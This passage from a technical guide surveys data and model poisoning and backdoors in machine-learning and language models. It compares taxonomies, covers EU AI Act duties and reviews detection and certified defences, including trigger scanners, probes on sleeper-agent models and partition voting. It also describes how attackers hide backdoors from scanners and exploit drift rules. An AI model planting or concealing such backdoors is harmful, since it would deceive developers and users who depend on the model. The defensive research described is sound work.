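| False "not spam" reports to Gmail | data poisoning | data poisoning | AML.T0020 |
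| New images at a dataset's lapsed addresses | data poisoning | data poisoning through the supply chain | AML.T0020, after a supply-chain compromise |
| BadNets, by a hired trainer | supply-chain model poisoning | backdoor poisoning | AML.T0018 |
| Model replacement in federated learning | development-environment model poisoning, roughly | model poisoning | AML.T0018 |
| PoisonGPT | supply-chain model poisoning | model poisoning through the supply chain | AML.T0018, then a supply-chain compromise |
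| PoisonedRAG | data poisoning | indirect prompt injection | a separate technique, RAG Poisoning |

The schemes agree about the first two attacks but differ on BadNets, because its attacker both poisoned the data and delivered the model. The Exchange classifies the attack by how the customer got the network, NIST by what the network does when the trigger appears, and MITRE by what the attacker did to the model. Someone who searched ATLAS only for AML.T0020 would miss this attack, even though it uses mislabelled training images.

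Three sources classify the attack in PoisonedRAG differently. Vassilev and colleagues treat poisoning a knowledge base as a technique of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where the system will read it. The AI Exchange counts it as data poisoning, and MITRE lists it as a separate technique without assigning it to either category. A team comparing its incident counts with another team's needs to know which convention each used, particularly for retrieval attacks, because they take little effort and the choice of convention could affect a large share of the total.

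OWASP's cross-references have been uneven. The unofficial Japanese translation, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, includes AML.T0018 and ML07:2023, the machine-learning list's entry on transfer learning attacks, among its related frameworks. ML02, on data poisoning, would have matched much of the text more closely. The 2026 edition replaced the links in each entry with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and gives the version of each. According to Invicti, the nine include ATLAS, two NIST documents on risk management and the agentic list, but not OWASP's Machine Learning Top 10 or the NIST taxonomy of attacks. The appendix therefore does not link LLM05:2026 to ML02 or ML08.

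### What the EU AI Act requires

Unlike the voluntary schemes above, Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act is law, though it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pretrained components used in training, which it calls model poisoning. The same requirement covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

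The Act's definition of "model poisoning" is narrower than OWASP's. It clearly covers a developer fine-tuning a tampered open model, but not someone editing the parameters of a finished model, although the general duty to resist alteration would still apply there. The same goes for documents planted in a retrieval store, which are neither training data nor a component used in training.

The loan scenario from OWASP's machine-learning list would fall under the Act because assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Spam filtering isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 15(4) addresses accidental model skewing by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 15(5) addresses deliberate skewing. Its phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves some doubt about whether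 it covers a customer who sends false feedback from a valid account, though its specific duty on data poisoning has no such wording.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

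## Tracing data and detecting poison

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to prevent and detect data poisoning but doesn't prescribe how. The simplest measure is provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. Good records reveal tampering, but they can't show whether the data was already poisoned when it arrived. Detecting that requires examining the data or looking for a backdoor in the finished model.

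### What signatures and records can prove

In May 2025, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance itself, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends hashes, digital signatures and a ledger that people can add to but not alter. For the email provider, this would work as follows:

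1. When a batch of emails arrives, the provider computes its hash and signs it, together with a note of the source.
2. Anyone who relabels or edits the emails stores a new version and signs that, instead of overwriting the old one.
3. Before each training run, software checks the signatures. If a check fails, the provider stops the run and audits the database.

This would expose an intruder who relabelled 200 stored emails overnight, because the emails would no longer match the signed hash and the intruder would have no key to sign a new version. An insider with a key could sign one, but the ledger would record whose key was used.

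A machine-learning bill of materials lists the datasets and earlier models that went into a model, with their versions, hashes and suppliers. OWASP recommends keeping one, for instance in its CycloneDX format. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, a company can look up which of its models were trained on it.

Publishers can also sign finished models. OWASP notes that a model consists of many files, including settings and the code that prepares its input, and that changing any of them can affect how the model behaves. A signature that covered only the weights would not have revealed the tampering in Düzgün's five GGUF models, where attackers had changed only the chat template.

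| Attack | Would hashes or signatures reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder relabels stored training emails | yes, if the provider signed them first |
| Someone alters a purchased dataset during delivery | yes, if the seller signed it |
| New images appear at a dataset's lapsed addresses | yes, if the dataset lists hashes |
| PoisonGPT, uploaded under a lookalike name | only if users insist on the real publisher's signature |
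| A false Wikipedia edit lands just before a snapshot | no, because the snapshot already contains it |
| SpamBayes trains on an attacker's spam | no, because the spam is genuine mail from outside |
| Customers send false "not spam" reports | no, because the accounts are valid |
| A hired trainer plants a backdoor | no, because the trainer signs the tampered model |

In the last four rows, the model would still learn what the attacker wanted even though the records would be accurate. NSA acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are signed details attached to a picture or video. They show who made and edited it, but not whether it is true.

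The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier that hasn't detected the poison can still honestly sign such a certificate. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data if they can't check it themselves, and call filtering at that scale a best-effort task.

### Finding poisoned examples in a training set

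A network that learns a backdoor has to represent the trigger somewhere, and a defender can use this to find the examples that taught it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Take all the examples with one label, say "bird", and record the features R(xᵢ) that a late layer computes for each.
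3. Subtract the average R̂ of these features from each example's.
4. Find v, the direction in which the centred features vary most.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Drop the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every label, and train a new network on what is left.

Suppose the features of clean birds vary by a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the images labelled "bird" are planes with a trigger, whose features lie 12 units from the clean average. The distance between the groups adds 0.05 · 0.95 · 12², or 6.8, to the variance along the line between them. The variance is then 7.8 along that line and 1 in any perpendicular direction, so v lies along the line. The poison shifts the overall average 0.6 units towards it, so a typical poisoned image scores (12 − 0.6)², or 130, while a clean bird three standard deviations from the clean average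 scores at most 13.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the groups' average features, σ limits how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 10% poison, the averages have to be 7.7σ apart, at 1% about 24σ, and at 0.1% about 77σ. The method can work below these distances, but the guarantee is gone. Rare poison adds little variance, and v may then follow some ordinary difference, such as that between flying and perching birds.

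Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger, to a class of 5,000. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 highlighted runs. The worst run left 57 of 250, and its backdoor had also been the weakest before removal, working on 74% of triggered images. After retraining, networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained without poisoned images did.

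The method discards a lot of good data because the defender doesn't know which class contains poison. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned images from every class. With 250 poisoned images, they remove 375 images from each of ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93% in the highlighted runs. The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. A defender who guessed 100 when there were 250 would remove 150 images per class and leave at least 100 poisoned images in place.

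**Activation clustering** assumes, like spectral signatures, that the network represents poisoned and clean examples differently. It uses similar features but splits each class into two groups of similar examples instead of looking for one direction. A small, distinct group suggests that the label covers two different kinds of examples.

Attackers can make that assumption false. *BadNets* poison carries wrong labels, so a plane labelled "bird" still produces the features of a plane in the network, apart from those that detect the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have nearly the same features as clean ones. The paper tested spectral signatures on classes with 100 poisoned images each, restricted the search to the poisoned class, and let the defence flag 135 images. It flagged no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost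 half of them for one pair.

Another check, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how each example affects the model's performance and removes those that lower it. This should work against the dictionary spam sent to SpamBayes, which made the filter visibly worse. It is of little use against a backdoor, because the poison hardly changes performance on clean data.

These methods are even harder to apply to language models. Pretraining text has no labels to divide it into classes, and the 250 poisoned documents in the largest model's training data in that experiment were about one part in 620,000. To meet Tran and colleagues' condition, poison that rare would have to lie more than 1,900σ from ordinary text. A developer could raise the poison's share by first grouping the text by topic, but an attacker can spread the poison over many topics. Outlier detection also assumes that most of the data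 is clean. When a company fine-tunes on a dataset that someone else generated, as in the tests by Draganov and colleagues, every example may be poisoned, so none stands out.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A company that downloads a model usually has no training data to inspect. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, works from the model and a set of clean images. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model classify every image as t. A mask m marks which pixels the patch covers, and a pattern q gives their colours. The search minimises

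Σ ℓ( f((1 − m) · x + m · q), t ) + λ · |m|

where the sum runs over clean images x and the second term penalises large masks. To turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign honestly, the patch has to cover most of the sign. If the model has a backdoor, a patch the size of a sticky note is enough. A class whose smallest patch is far smaller than those of the other classes is therefore suspect, and the patch itself is a rough copy of the trigger.

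The method assumes a small trigger and a model with few possible answers. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested both assumptions at scale by having research teams compete to pick out tampered models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the competing teams had other models to compare with, but the signs of tampering became too faint to detect in large models. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing and was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

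Reconstruction can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a backdoor. A user would want to know about either weakness, but an alarm doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

A person may have to judge the triggers that the search reconstructs, which often look like noise. One TrojAI team used an image generator to clean them up and entered the results in a competition where 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Of the 100 people, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

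Backdoors with less reliable triggers were harder to detect in some tests. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random tampered model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In a round on language models, detectors from four teams reached 1 on a test set in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly 0.5. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, the median drop in AUC was under 0.05. An attacker who gets many attempts may still gain by accepting a lower success rate if that makes the backdoor harder to detect.

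### Reading a model's activations

A language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads text, can reveal that a backdoor is active. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. A high score means the activations resemble those in the examples of bad behaviour used to train the probe.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on sleeper agent models detected impending misbehavior with an AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on generic pairs of contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

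The TrojAI results are slightly lower, with probes on backdoored language models averaging an AUC of 0.935 when only the best layer for each backdoor is counted. The attacker's training method made the largest difference. The average was 0.998 when the planted text always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

Reese and colleagues also found that if only the poisoned examples contain a trigger-like phrase, such probes may just learn to spot the phrase. Adding similar but harmless phrases to the clean examples removed this shortcut. Probes on the model's input then did no better than chance, but accuracy recovered within the first few of the model's 32 layers.

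*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces what happens between the trigger and the answer in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's makers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that switches it from English to French. After the trigger appeared, probes that identify the language of a text still gave "English" through the middle layers and into the later ones. A defender looking for signs of the planted behaviour in those layers would have missed it.

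*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports on similar backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off the feature that best detects a backdoor might therefore leave the backdoor working.

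Probes are more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing a model before buying it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that probing methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. A probe trained on generic examples doesn't need those prompts for training, but it still cannot detect the backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

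### Scanners for open-weight language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse's approach doesn't carry over, because a language model chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of often more than 32,000, and five fragments can form over 10²² different triggers. The scanner narrows the search by making the model reveal its own training data:

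1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with memorised training examples, and poisoned ones appear more often than clean ones.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score.
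4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

score(x) = γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)

and low values are suspicious. A measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to x, which is unusually little for a trigger. H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is, which collapses when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is high when the model would still give its usual answer.

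The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed hostile reply, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the real one. An inexact trigger can work because backdoors often respond to parts of the real one. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger worked about half the time.

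Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18. The rate matters because most models on a public hub are presumably clean. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

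Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is true of steps 1 to 3, but step 4 needs a way to recognise a bad answer. For the insecure-code models, they used a program that looks for security flaws, so the defender has to know insecure code is the danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed replies and is not a "silver bullet".

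The approach also depends on the model having memorised a fixed trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, by having the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested a simpler version of step 1 rather than the whole scanner, but it suggests that a scanner would find much less when the trigger is based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the planted behaviour and the model's internals, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

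In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test defences for cases where the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

Testing word fragments one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random fragments, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked the fragments by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. A real defender would do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged.

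In several models, so many random fragments acted as triggers that the ranking was of little use. In one safety classifier, 97% of them changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Real triggers suppress the influence of the parameters behind the model's normal behaviour more strongly than random fragments do, so Hughes and colleagues measured this suppression for each fragment and filtered out most of the false triggers.

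The weights-only scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for the scan.

| Method | What the defender needs | Triggers it can find | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | the model's files and a test for bad answers | fixed phrases the model has memorised | 36 of 41 with fixed replies, 5 of 6 with insecure code |
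| Hughes and colleagues, fragment search | the feared behaviour and the trigger's position | single fragments on the list | trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 |
| Hughes and colleagues, gradient search | the model's files and the feared behaviour | short strings, in principle | none |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | the model's files | fixed phrases | 14 of 14, or 0 of 16 after the attacker adapted |

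Hiding a backdoor can weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's activations and answers on ordinary inputs, so that only triggered inputs looked different. Backdoors that made the model negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training ruined. The success rate of backdoors that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests fell from 39% to 9%. A scanner that worked perfectly on ordinary models would still miss the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

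### How OWASP's detection advice holds up

OWASP recommends **held-out validation** as a defense against data poisoning. It can reveal an availability attack, but *BadNets* showed that it cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies models that process computer code, warns that existing attacks could even lead developers to prefer the model trained on poisoned data.

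More varied tests can reveal a backdoor's side effects. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors moved scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 points, although the average over four general tests barely changed. Scores rose for some backdoors and fell for others. A defender would need a matching clean model to notice the shift, and they call access to one unrealistic.

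**Anomaly detection** has the best supporting evidence, but mostly for mislabelled images that make up several percent of a class. OWASP recommends two thresholds, one for discarding strongly unusual examples and a lower one for sending doubtful ones to a person for review. It also warns that the filter can remove rare but valid data.

For data that arrives over time, the NSA suggests that slow changes are probably drift and abrupt ones are probably attacks. Attackers can exploit this rule by making changes gradually. In the weekly filter example, the sender got unblocked in four weeks without any change larger than 0.09. The rule can also produce false alarms, because a real news event can change what people write overnight. Abrupt changes are still worth investigating, but a slow change is weak evidence that no attacker caused it.

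**Monitoring training loss** is on OWASP's list for language models, but it helps only if the developer records the loss for individual examples, because the usual loss curve is an average. Suppose the gibberish in the 250 poisoned documents had a loss of 11 per token and ordinary text a loss of 2. At one token in 620,000, the gibberish would raise the average by about 0.000015, far too little to see.

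Individual losses are more informative, at least early in training. In the toy spam filter with a backdoor, a spam email labelled "legitimate" starts with a loss of 3.9, while a typical genuine email starts with 0.02. Once the filter has learned the trigger, the poisoned email's loss falls to about 0.007, so a developer who checked losses only at the end of training would see nothing wrong. Clean-label poison may never have an unusual loss, and fluent text like Hu and colleagues' planted documents shouldn't look very different from other prose.

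## Training methods that limit the damage, and recovery afterwards

Some poisoned examples will get past any check on the data, because attackers can make them look ordinary. Developers can choose training methods that limit how much those examples change the model, though these methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat. If the model is poisoned anyway, they have to repair or replace it.

### Bounds on the damage after filtering

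The midpoint spam filter described earlier has its cutoff at 5, halfway between a legitimate average of 2 and a spam average of 8. An attacker needed four messages scoring 10, labelled "legitimate", to get a spam message scoring 6 delivered. Suppose the provider now discards every message labelled "legitimate" that scores above 6. The most effective poison left to the attacker scores exactly 6, and k such messages make the legitimate average

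(10 · 2 + k · 6) / (10 + k)

Ten of them move the cutoff to exactly 6, a tie with the target message, so the attacker needs eleven to get that message through. However many messages the attacker sends, the rule keeps the legitimate average below 6 and the cutoff below 7, so the filter always blocks spam that scores 7 or more.

The provider could choose 6 because it knew what clean mail looks like. Suppose instead it discards anything more than 4 points above the average of all messages labelled "legitimate". On clean data, the limit is still 6. But six poisoned messages scoring 8 raise the average to 4.25 and the limit to 8.25, so the provider keeps them and the cutoff moves to 6.13. The attacker now gets through with six messages instead of eleven.

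Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such limits for support vector machines. Their result is roughly

worst loss on new data ≤ min over θ of [ L_clean(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

where the maximum runs over every example the filter would accept, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Losses are never negative, so a model's loss on the clean data can't exceed its loss on clean and poisoned data together. Training picks the parameters with the lowest combined loss, so the combined loss of any other parameters is an upper limit. The attacker can raise that limit most by placing all the poison where the model does worst. The bound is approximate because it assumes plenty of clean data and a filter that discards little of value.

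The filter discarded examples that were too far from the average of their class. It was tested with the true class averages, which no real defender knows, and with averages estimated from the poisoned data.

| Task | Poison added | Error without poison | Error, true averages | Error, estimated averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
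| Film reviews, positive or negative | 3% | 12% | 23% | not reported |

With true averages, the calculated limits on error were 7% for the digits and 10% for dogs and fish, so no attack could do much better than the ones tested. With estimated averages, the image tasks were still safe with up to 5% poisoned data. The film reviews were vulnerable even with true averages. The reviews have 89,527 words as features, most of them irrelevant, so an attacker has a lot of room to build harmful examples that look normal.

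Steinhardt and colleagues present the method as a way to assess a filter during design, since computing the bound requires clean data. The bound doesn't cover deep networks, and it limits only the average loss, which hardly changes if the attacker just wants one phishing message delivered. A follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), argues that filters of this kind fail against better attacks.

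### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence can protect individual predictions. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed one that works with any kind of model:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
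3. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

Suppose 250 models classify a photo, and 151 vote "bird", 90 vote "plane" and 9 give other answers. Adding one poisoned example changes one part of the training data, and so at most one model. At worst that model switches from "bird" to "plane", which narrows the gap from 61 votes to 59. After 30 poisoned examples the vote is at worst 121 to 120, and "bird" still wins. In general, the answer can't change unless the number of additions and removals exceeds half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may have a different hash and land in another part.

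The guarantee doesn't require clean data. If at most 30 examples in the training set are poison, removing them would not change the answer. The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger, but it only ensures that the answer matches what an unpoisoned set of models would give for the same input, trigger included.

The cost is that each model sees only a small part of the data.

| Benchmark | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on at least half of test images |
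|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none, as the vote is usually wrong |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. On MNIST, the method loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, using 50 parts lowers accuracy by about 22 points from the 92% that Turner and colleagues' ordinary networks reached, and it protects half the photos against nine added images out of 50,000. Their backdoor attack poisoned at least 75 images. Using more parts doesn't help on CIFAR-10, because the models become so weak that their votes are spread across many classes.

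The method does much better if the attacker can only change labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the images without labels and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels for half the test images. This would suit a provider worried about dishonest labellers, but it offers no protection against clean-label attacks, which change the images.

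Training many models on parts of the data can take less time than training one large model on all of it. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used smaller models as the number of parts grew, since a model trained on less data can be smaller. On 1.28 million ImageNet photos, training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But classifying 50,000 photos took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14.

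Better voting rules, such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), may offer little further gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that can learn from fewer examples.

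A spam provider could split its feedback by account instead of at random. Each account would then affect only one model, and the guarantee would cover a number of malicious accounts instead of malicious reports. Wang and Feizi describe a variant that splits data by time, which protects against attacks that start too late or are too short to change the result. With one model for each week of a year, a four-week campaign of false "not spam" reports could change at most four of the 52 votes. But most of those models would be trained without any recent spam.

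### When OWASP's ensemble advice works

OWASP's entry on data poisoning, ML02, recommends combining several models trained on "different subsets of the training data". But different subsets can overlap, which weakens or removes the guarantee. If each of the 250 models trains on a random half of the data, one poisoned example reaches about 125 of them. Only 31 have to switch for "plane" to beat "bird", so that one example could be enough. If each model trains on a random tenth, one example reaches about 25 models, and two poisoned examples could be enough.

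The subsets must therefore be disjoint, and each example's subset must depend only on the example itself. Otherwise, adding one example could move others to different subsets and change many models at once.

The guarantee also depends on the number of models. If three models trained on disjoint parts of the data all agree, their answer is guaranteed against only one poisoned example. A small ensemble, or one whose models share training data, may still weaken real attacks, but OWASP's advice doesn't specify how much protection to expect.

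OWASP's AI Exchange is closer to the condition, since it describes randomly splitting the training set. It also says developers can ignore a model whose output deviates from the others, because this indicates possible manipulation. That test works poorly when the training set is split into many small parts. Each of the 250 CIFAR-10 models was right only about a third of the time, so they often disagreed without any attack. The Exchange also warns that ensembles work less well as the amount of poisoned data rises.

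### Why voting doesn't suit large language models

To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the gap in the vote has to be at least 500, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the 11 trillion tokens in the NIST taxonomy's estimate were divided among 500 models, each would get 22 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, about 1/500 the size of the single model the developer could train on all the data.

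Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that voting is also harder with text. A classifier gives one answer from a short list, whereas a language model picks each token from about 50,000, based on the tokens before it. If the models vote on whole answers, each may word its answer differently, so that no answer gets many votes. If they vote token by token, a change to one token can change everything after it, so the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. Token-by-token voting also requires all the models to finish one token before any can start the next.

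Ghitu and Wicker therefore certified only the tuning stage. They split 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools into 500 parts of 100 and tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untuned model. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different valid tool, though the vote could still be wrong.

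Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them all at once on enough hardware would remove the delay. Tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but cut accuracy to 54% and the number of changes it could tolerate to 163. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data, which all 500 models share.

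They also split a public set of human preference ratings into 20 parts and tuned small models on each part with DPO. With plain voting, one poisoned rating couldn't change the first token of the answer for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine poisoned ratings, this was true for 10% to 46% of prompts.

Voting reduced the success of a real attack by more than these guarantees would suggest. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the ratings, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut it to 5.7%. Every part of the training data probably contained poison, so the guarantee didn't apply. An attacker who planned for the voting might succeed more often.

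Voting also gives no protection if the attacker supplies the whole dataset, as in the attack Draganov and colleagues designed to make a model favour Catholicism. Their attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, so they recommend also examining the trained model's internals and auditing its behaviour.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy is a property of a training method. Researchers designed it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data, but a method that hides every single record also limits what any single record can do. In its simplest form, a randomised training method is ε-differentially private if changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing m examples can then multiply it by at most

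e^(mε)

Here a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a spam filter trained on clean data has a 1% chance of delivering a certain phishing message. An attacker with ten poisoned emails can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 50, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee offers no protection.

Developers usually do this by changing gradient descent. At each step they cap the size of every example's gradient, sum the capped gradients and add random noise. In the toy filter with a backdoor, the cap limits how far each poisoned email can push the weight on the trigger, and the noise can outweigh the effect of a few such emails.

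The noise also hides what the model could learn from a few genuine examples, so accuracy falls, most of all on rare kinds of input. More data reduces this effect. A provider that publishes the average of n scores between 0 and 10 has to add noise with a typical size of about 10/(nε). At ε = 0.1, the noise is as large as the whole scale with ten messages, but only about 0.01 with 10,000.

The guarantee is too weak to protect language models against known attacks. Keeping the factor for 250 documents no higher than e, about 2.7, would require an ε of at most 0.004. Developers who train deep networks this way often accept values between 1 and 10, and even at ε = 1 the factor is e^250, which is too large to be a useful limit. Capping the gradients might still weaken a real backdoor, but that has to be tested for each attack. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work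 on making the method more practical for language models by choosing better noise for fine-tuning.

### Rollback and retraining

After discovering an attack, a developer can restore a version of the model or data from before it. OWASP lists versioning and rollback among its standard controls for data quality. The provider in the weekly filter example could restore the spam estimate of 0.80 from before the fake reports began, but it would need to know when the attack started. It would also lose four weeks of genuine reports about that sender unless it could separate them from the fake ones.

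Rollback helps less when the pretraining data is poisoned. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the text, the first one appears on average 0.4% of the way through, so almost every saved copy of the model has already been trained on some of them.

Retraining from scratch removes the poison's influence completely if the developer has found all of it. If some remains, the new model learns the trigger again, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion*. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training set had been manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated data before retraining wasn't enough. In a training set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 manipulated images, more than the 75 that worked for Turner and colleagues. A developer who found 80% of 1,250 poisoned documents would miss 250. Partial detection can therefore achieve nothing against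 an attacker who supplied several times as much poison as necessary.

### More clean data

Developers can also add clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, which OWASP recommends when there are few of them. This is sound advice against label flipping, where clean and poisoned examples compete, but doubtful against a backdoor, where the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present, changing the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack success rate.

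Further training on clean data after an attack gives mixed results. The survey *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it weakens some attacks on instruction tuning but doesn't protect against all attacks, and that adding clean examples to the prompt can also help. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests, the backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, then faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes French and English models with harmless backdoors planted on purpose, reports that the triggers still worked reliably although the model saw each poisoned sample only once among trillions of tokens.

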